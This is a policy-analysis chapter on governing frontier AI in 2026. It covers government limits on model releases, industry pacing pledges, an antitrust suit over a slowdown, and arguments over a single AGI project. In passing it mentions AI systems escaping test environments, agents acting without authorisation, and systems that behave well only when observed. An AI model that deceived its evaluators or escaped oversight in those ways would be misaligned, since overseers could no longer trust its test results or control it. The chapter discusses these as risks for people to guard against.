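A control on who may use a released model has little effect on what happens before release. The Hugging Face attack took place during an OpenAI test less than two weeks after the controls on Fable ended, and Anthropic's first break-in happened in April, before Fable was a product. Neither a licence for foreign customers nor 30 days of early access for the government would have closed the faulty connections. These cases do not show that central control always works so badly.

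### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government asked OpenAI to limit its initial release but did not legally order it to. OpenAI said on 26 June that it had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities, and that it was starting with a small group of partners "at their request". TechSpot (2026) cites a report that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had raised concerns, and that the administration would approve customers case by case. The administration apparently wanted to let intelligence agencies find threats before hostile governments or criminals got access.

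OpenAI complied but objected to making this the usual procedure, because it kept the best tools from users who needed them, including businesses and software developers. It planned a general release within weeks. The restriction was milder than Anthropic's because OpenAI did not have to withdraw a product customers already relied on. But OpenAI probably did not feel free to refuse, since Commerce had suspended Anthropic's models two weeks earlier.

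### Licensing without a licensing law

Many observers saw this as licensing. Fortune (2026) called it a mandatory licensing regime that was "ad hoc and opaque", and quoted Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab describing it as a "backdoor licensing regime".

Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, similarly complained in *Leviathan Waking* (2026) that there was no text for him to analyse and "no actual policy to criticize". He compared the situation to a country with a large drug industry and no drug regulator, whose officials boast that they will never license medicines until a company warns them about one of its own products. Without written rules, a developer cannot know beforehand what would get its model suspended, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat rivals equally.

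The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a person who uses Fable sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, but never receives the model. Export rules generally concern the release of a technology, such as its source code. The government could reply that a foreign company might copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. But the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct its source code. Mayer Brown adds that a bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. On 23 June, one of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

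Kessler made clear in July that the department could use this power again. Asked what would happen if the next developer did not come forward voluntarily, he said companies knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models. Developers therefore have reason to fear the consequences of staying out of the June scheme, even though it is formally voluntary.

Ball had proposed an alternative a year earlier. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argued that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers instead of particular models or uses. Such a law could cover how a company secures its tests and unreleased models, where the failures of 2026 occurred. It would also apply equally to Anthropic and OpenAI. Ball now has an interest in the question, since he took a job at OpenAI in June, according to *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump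 Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026).

### The September proposals and the White House accord

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate the pace of development, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever others did. By the time Lorica wrote in November, it had given METR researchers access similar to that of employees.

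Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day that the industry should "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella as another supporter, but notes that these leaders did not agree on how to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety concerns.

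Trump dismissed the fears as a hoax, but on 29 September he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord, described in the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

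The accord resembles the pledges in the race model, except that nobody slows down a company that breaks it. Such a company risks embarrassment, and perhaps the anger of an administration that has already shut down one developer's models. The announced measures also concern oversight within companies, so they aren't the slower pace Amodei wanted.

### Would a freeze lock in the leaders?

Smaller firms object that a freeze would protect the companies already in front. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI with backing from the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that whoever had the strongest model when a freeze began would dominate the market. He estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said a "privately coordinated slowdown" would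 favour the few companies with the most computing power, money and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that smaller rivals might have to sell themselves to a leading company or close.

Bellamy and Frosst work for organisations that would lose from a freeze. The leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, were both considering selling shares to the public, and a slower race would protect the lead that makes those shares valuable. It might also save them some of the enormous cost of keeping up. NPR discloses that it receives money from Anthropic.

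Whether the objection holds depends on who has to stop. A developer six months behind the leaders and moving at the same pace would still be six months behind after everyone stopped for three months, but only three months behind if the leaders alone stopped. A limit that applied only above a certain level of ability would similarly let followers catch up until they reached it. Leaders would then lose part of their advantage, so they would be less likely to propose such a limit just to protect themselves.

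Rules that impose fixed costs can also entrench large firms. If an outside audit costs $10 million a year, it takes 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but 10 per cent at one that earns $100 million. Applying the rules only to the largest developers, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, largely avoids this problem.

An exemption for smaller developers could let a firm six months behind the leaders reach the same dangerous abilities without taking the same precautions. To prevent this, the exemption would have to end once a developer's systems reached a given level of ability, whatever the developer's size. Some small firms would still face high costs, but only those whose systems could do serious harm.

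### May rival companies agree to slow down?

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

The plaintiffs object to a private agreement among competitors. Huamani reports that they do not object to a company slowing down on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) adds that they also accept the companies' right to ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if such private agreements controlled its safety.

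AI developers that agreed to slow down for safety reasons might still violate antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to compete on price when seeking work. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that antitrust law does not permit a defence based on the idea that competition itself is harmful. Developers that defended a slowdown by saying competition was dangerous would be making a similar argument.

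But the plaintiffs first have to show that there was an agreement. Several executives publicly supported the same idea on one day, but rivals can adopt similar policies without making a deal. Amodei and Altman made matching promises about evaluators, and keeping those promises need not slow anyone down. The plaintiffs, who are subscribers, would also have to show that a slowdown harmed them.

Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government to mediate, or at least to grant a narrow waiver for conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Altman was right about some measures, since a company can admit evaluators or secure its test systems by itself. An agreement between companies on how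 fast to train new models carries much more legal risk.

Public rules would remove most of that risk and address part of Frosst's complaint. If Congress or a regulator set the pace, smaller firms could argue their case openly, and a court could review the result. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have called for binding national rules. Public control could still be unfair, since large companies can lobby regulators, and the June suspension was an act of government. But under a written law, firms would at least know what they had to do and could challenge officials who exceeded it.

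### Chinese developers

Another common objection is that Chinese developers would continue while American ones slowed down. Trump wrote that only China was happy about the fears of AI. American firms already have Chinese alternatives for some work. Hugging Face, for example, used a downloadable Chinese model after the July attack.

Amodei accepts that a global slowdown needs China's participation. He wrote that an agreement must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be limited enough that a violation would not threaten a country's survival. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, went further and proposed a negotiated freeze on training and releasing new models until both governments could ensure that people kept control of them.

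Chinese state media were suspicious, and Tom's Hardware quotes *China Daily*'s complaint that a global framework without China "is not quite global". Tom's Hardware reports that Amodei's essay also expressed a wish to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. Each side therefore has grounds to suspect that the other wants safety rules for commercial or military advantage. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, but neither is an agreement to slow down.

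The objection that China would take the lead is strongest against a long American freeze on training. It is much weaker against rules for securing tests, because those slow developers only slightly and an escaped AI system could harm the country that built it. A developer that has to spend a week checking its network before a dangerous experiment is unlikely to lose the lead to China as a result.

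### Rules before harm or damages afterwards

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, answers that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is a fair reply to the claim that regulation must ruin an industry, but it is little help in judging whether licensing suits AI.

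The stronger argument for acting in advance is that some harm is too large for anyone to pay for. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell showed that the threat of a lawsuit deters a company too little when the damage could exceed everything it owns. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The average loss to the public is $50 billion, but the developer can lose at most $500 billion, so its own average loss is $5 billion. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Insurance could help, but Lorica points out that insurers have little past data for pricing such risks. If the harm includes many deaths, no payment could make up for it.

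Shavell also wrote that companies often know more about their risks than regulators do, which is a reason to prefer lawsuits. The dispute over Fable may be an example, since Anthropic says the government reacted to an ability that many other models already had. Licensing is therefore easiest to justify for systems that could cause enormous damage and whose abilities a regulator can test. For ordinary products, courts can usually settle claims after harm occurs.

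### Proposals before the midterm elections

Lorica reviewed the proposals under discussion on 2 November, the day before the midterm elections. He thought Congress might consider them more seriously if Democrats won at least one chamber. He acknowledges his bias, saying that he considers an AI catastrophe unlikely and is generally cautious about new regulation.

The most ambitious proposals would pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces better AI systems. Lorica objects that nobody has defined it clearly enough to enforce a ban. For example, it would be unclear whether a programmer who uses an AI agent to speed up training is breaking the law. Another proposal would make companies release a model to the public for three to nine months before using it in their own research. Lorica doubts this would work, because public use may not reveal what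 a model would do with access to a company's research tools and training systems.

He is much more favourable to rules for securing the places where developers train and test their models. He would also require companies to watch for unauthorised activity by agents and report serious incidents. These rules would leave developers free to try different ideas, and they address the failures that led to the break-ins. He also supports independent testing but warns against letting developers choose and pay their testers, as banks did with the credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

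Lorica expected many of the proposals to have trouble becoming law. He thought some might instead become loyalty tests for candidates in the 2028 Democratic presidential primary.

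## A single AI project and the range of safety research

Most of the proposals Lorica reviewed would leave several American companies building advanced AI under common rules. The strongest form of central control would merge those companies into one project, or close all but the leader. Its supporters usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any economically useful task as well as people and more cheaply. They hope a developer without rivals would have time to make such a system safe.

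Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should prepare for very powerful AI. Their best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, though they hold this view loosely. They think anyone who feels sure that merging would be good is overconfident.

### Racing, security and power

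Merging would end most of the racing between American companies. Hadshar and Davidson expect this to help less than it seems, because teams inside the project might still compete, and because the government could restrain separate companies with rules. Competition can also improve safety. Companies may look for faults in one another's systems, or publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals. In 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, an example of competition reducing safety, and OpenAI made a matching promise to admit outside evaluators, an example of competition improving it.

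Merging the American developers into one project could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling the companies' computing power might increase the American lead, which would leave more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own developers, or by trying harder to steal from the American project or sabotage it. The merged project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive, which would slow it down. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China could also find it politically hard to pause later, however far ahead it was.

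Security is a better argument for merging. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to spend on each, but it would also be a more tempting target. Suppose spies have a 30 per cent chance of stealing the weights from a single project and a 20 per cent chance of stealing them from each of three smaller companies. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the three loses its weights is 49 per cent. To bring that down to 30 per cent, each company would have to cut its own risk to about 11 per cent. Hadshar and Davidson think the US government could provide or require security that strong, though they say they are not security experts.

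Their main objection is that merging concentrates power. A single project would have no rivals with the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would not need to sell its best systems to compete, so the rest of the world might have only much weaker ones. It would also probably work more closely with the government than several companies could, if only because there is just one president. All of this could make a coup easier, especially if someone secretly trained the project's systems to obey a small group.

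Unlike honeybee workers, which police one another, a merged project would have no peers to police it. Laws could require it to sell access or submit to oversight, but Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such laws would hold once the project was powerful enough to ignore them. A company with competitors, by contrast, has to sell its products to survive.

They say they could change their minds if separate companies proved impossible to secure, if the government proved unable to regulate them, or if China turned out to have too little computing power to respond. Their view also depends on how they compare the dangers. They put the chance of a catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong goals at under 10 per cent, and someone who thought the chance was much higher might accept more concentrated power to reduce it.

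Some arrangements fall between a full merger and open competition. One project could train the basic models and test them for safety, then let many companies adapt them and sell access. Or the companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between a good and a bad version of either system matters more than the number of projects.

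### An international project

Forethought has since considered dividing control of a single project among several countries. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill tentatively favours this over a purely American project or regulated private development. His model is Intelsat, a consortium that a group of countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites.

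The founding members would be the United States and eight allies, including the countries that make essential chipmaking equipment. They would agree to stop training the most advanced models outside the project. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would also need the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. Each founder would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres, in case the United States tried to seize control.

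Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) helps explain these safeguards. If AI systems began to improve AI rapidly, the first project to build AGI might gain such a large advantage over every army and economy that it became a world government in practice. In that case, an autocratic project would be disastrous, so it would be better for several democracies to share control and for the arrangement to expire after a fixed time.

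MacAskill counts reduced innovation among the drawbacks of an international project compared with private companies. But his project would hire one or more existing companies, so it could keep separate teams with separate ideas. He has also become less sure that the world needs such a project. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he now thinks it more likely that AI will improve itself less explosively, and that companies will solve the main safety problems because they have a financial incentive to.

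### Each developer as another chance of catastrophe

Supporters of merging AI projects also argue that having more projects increases the risk of catastrophe even if nobody races. They draw on *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that destroys civilisation. Each project that builds a very powerful system takes another draw. If attack is easier than defence, a safe system may offer little protection against a dangerous one built a few months later.

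The usual reply is that each project is also another attempt to solve the safety problem. One company might find a cheap method that everyone could adopt, or prove that ordinary training produces deceptive systems and persuade the others to stop. Safe systems might also help contain an unsafe one, but if the only project built an unsafe system, there would be no comparable system to help contain it.

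Both arguments rely on independence, and simple arithmetic shows how it cuts both ways. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose there are five approaches to making AI safe, each with a 20 per cent chance of working. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 per cent.

If they stand or fall together, it is still 20 per cent. Now suppose that each developer has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. For five independent developers, the chance that at least one does so is

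1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6 per cent,

compared with 2 per cent for a single developer.

The number of developers and the number of approaches can vary separately, which gives four combinations.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one approach works | Chance of catastrophe if none does |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers, five independent approaches | 67% | 9.6% |
| Five developers, one shared approach | 20% | 9.6% |
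| One project, five independent approaches | 67% | 2% |
| One project, one approach | 20% | 2% |

The worst arrangement is five developers who all rely on the same approach, because each extra developer adds danger without improving the chance of a solution. The best is a single project that pursues five different approaches, if such a project is possible and merging does not make it more dangerous. A merged project that escaped outside scrutiny might well take more risks, but its chance of catastrophe would have to rise from 2 to 9.6 per cent before it was as dangerous as the five developers combined.

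A safety method also has to spread to every developer, because one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a working approach completely removes the danger for any developer who uses it, and developers find it in time. If all five developers adopt whatever works, the overall chance of catastrophe falls to about 3 per cent, but if each uses only its own approach, it is still about 8 per cent. A single project with one approach would have a lower risk than either, at 1.6 per cent.

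Five developers that share their discoveries compare better with a single project when each developer is more dangerous. If each developer without a working approach had a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 32 per cent with five developers, 40 per cent with a single project trying one approach, and 16 per cent with a single project trying five. At that level of danger, finding a solution matters more than limiting the number of attempts. Five developers become safer than a single project with one approach when the risk per developer exceeds about 37 per cent.

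### Do more developers mean more approaches?

Merging competing AI developers could narrow the range of safety research if they explore different ways to make AI safe, but the evidence from 2025 suggests that their methods overlap a good deal.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven safety techniques by the conditions that might cause each to fail. Developers often combine techniques in the hope that one will catch what another misses, but this helps little if they all fail under the same conditions.

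Three of the seven techniques are cheap enough for companies to use readily. In the first, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In the second, another AI system rates the answers according to written principles. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger system. Dung and Mai found that these three share almost all their weaknesses. For example, each could fail if a system learned to behave well only during training, or if judging an answer were nearly as hard as producing it. Five companies that relied on these techniques would be much closer to the second row of the table than to the first.

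Two techniques with fewer shared weaknesses would cost much more. One is to build an AI that explains the world and answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. The other is to have people break hard tasks into parts that weaker AI systems can do, then train a stronger system on the results. Dung and Mai think that private companies are unlikely to pay for these techniques because they would fall behind, and that a well-funded public project might be better placed to try. If so, competition narrows the range of safety research, and some central funding would widen it.

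They are more hopeful about combining two moderately expensive techniques that fail in different ways. One has AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, and the other changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. They think the leading companies already have the equipment to test this combination, so it isn't a reason to merge them. Their whole comparison is theoretical and based on a small sample of techniques, and they describe it as highly uncertain. They did not survey what each company does.

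The companies' written promises differ more clearly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many of them taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, while the median was 18 per cent. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would score 54 per cent.

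The companies have therefore developed useful practices that most of their rivals lack. A merged project that began with only one company's policy might lose the others' better ideas, although companies can also copy one another without merging. Nearly all the companies share many of the same gaps. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored close to zero for having a process to discover new kinds of risk. These scores measure written promises, which may differ from what the companies do and reveal little about their technical methods.

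Companies can also test one another's models. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of a trial in which each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than its own to help with simulated misuse. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them but made more mistakes. Two teams in a merged project could also test each other's work, but they would answer to the same managers.

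Rivalry also hinders such tests. A few weeks before the results came out, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to its models for breaking the terms of service, although Anthropic said it would still allow safety testing. The trial covered only models that were already public, and each company chose which tests to run.

Developers sometimes give independent evaluators more access than ordinary users. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning, most of which users could not see. But METR disclosed that it needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff before publishing its report. Anthropic gave METR greater access in 2026. A merged project could be just as open, but if it refused, evaluators would have no other leading American developer to study, and the project would have no rival whose openness might embarrass it.

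### When scientists share less

Developers that start with different approaches may still abandon some of them too early. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) showed how this can happen to scientists who share all their results.

He imagined four medical researchers with an old treatment they understand well and a new one that is better. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on whichever treatment seems more promising, so only the last two test the new one. By bad luck, both get results that are one and a half times as likely if the new treatment is worse than if it is better. Once all four have seen both results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate falls to 0.46. All four now work on the old treatment, and because that work provides no information about the new one, they never discover their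 mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been 0.56, and she would have run another test.

Zollman then simulated groups of different sizes, in which researchers saw either everyone's results or only those of their two neighbours in a ring. The rings took much longer but settled on the better treatment more often, because a run of unlucky results reached fewer researchers and others kept testing. When he compared every possible network of up to six researchers, those with fewer connections were again more reliable but slower.

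Zollman's result applies only under narrow conditions, so it doesn't necessarily favour separate companies that keep their safety research to themselves. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) found this in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* when they repeated the simulations with other settings. In Zollman's version, the old treatment worked 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. A researcher would need about a million trials before that difference was twice the standard error. If the new treatment worked 60 per cent of the time, about a hundred trials would be enough.

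The advantage of sharing less disappeared when the treatments differed more, there were more researchers, or each researcher collected more data per round. In those cases, limited sharing only slowed everyone down. In the paper's 2016 preprint, the three philosophers called limited sharing "a robustly poor recommendation". In the published version they are milder, and allow that its advantage might occur in real research when learning is especially hard.

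Some questions about AI safety may be that hard. Few people work on them, and an experiment on today's models is weak evidence about how a technique would perform on a much more capable one. But Zollman's rings are a poor model of secretive companies, because good results eventually reach everyone in a ring, while discoveries that a company never publishes help nobody else. Slow answers also do more harm when developers are building more powerful systems in the meantime.

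There are safer ways to avoid giving up on a good idea too soon. Rosenstock and colleagues found that larger batches of data reduce the problem, so researchers could run bigger experiments before changing course. A funder could also pay one team to continue with an unpopular approach while all the teams share their results. A single project could do either if its managers were willing to fund work that most of their staff considered second best.

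### The Manhattan Project's parallel methods

The American programme to build an atomic bomb in the Second World War was a central project that funded several competing methods at once. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent of uranium-235, the form needed for a uranium bomb, and in 1942 nobody knew the fastest way to concentrate it. There were three leading ways to enrich uranium, and two kinds of reactor could make plutonium instead. *The New World* (1962), the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, describes how James Conant, one of the programme's leaders, argued for pursuing all five. The methods looked about equally promising, so dropping some early might have left officials with the slowest.

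The project did drop one enrichment method, the centrifuge, late in 1942. It then built enormous plants for the other two, one using magnets to separate the uranium and the other forcing uranium gas through fine barriers. These two plants cost about $1 billion, just over half of the project's total of about $1.9 billion. In 1944, with both behind schedule, the project added a third method, which used heat to separate uranium in liquid form.

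The methods worked best in sequence. In 1945 the heat plant raised the share of uranium-235 to just under 0.9 per cent, the gas plant raised it further, and the magnetic plant brought it to more than 80 per cent. If the managers had backed only the gas method, the most efficient in the long run, they probably would not have had enough uranium for a bomb that summer.

This was possible partly because the project's leaders feared that German scientists might be ahead. Losing a year seemed worse than wasting several hundred million dollars, and the government gave them the money. They also assigned the methods to different laboratories and contractors, each with its own staff and reasons to make its method work. They could measure progress directly by testing samples of uranium to see how much a plant had enriched it.

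However, the Manhattan Project nearly missed the third method, separation by heat, which its advisers had considered and rejected. The physicist Philip Abelson kept working on it for the US Navy, which was largely shut out of the project, and J. Robert Oppenheimer recommended it only after learning of Abelson's progress in 1944. A complete merger of American atomic research in 1942 might have ended Abelson's work.

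A merged AI project could copy the budget and the separate teams, but it would lack such a clear measure of success. A system that had learned to behave well only when observed could pass the same tests as a safe one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a report on how the US government might run such a project, makes assessing the difficulty of the safety problem its first priority. Managers who could not tell which approaches were working would have good reason to keep more of them, but they would also find the expense harder to justify.

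Central funders with less money and less urgency have been quicker to reduce the number of approaches they support. In 1986, after years of falling budgets for fusion research, the US Department of Energy closed a newly finished $372 million machine at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory before anyone had run an experiment on it. The machine used a design called a magnetic mirror, and the department concentrated on a rival design, the tokamak. Tokamaks had produced better results, so the decision may have been right, but it left physicists unable to find out what the machine could do.
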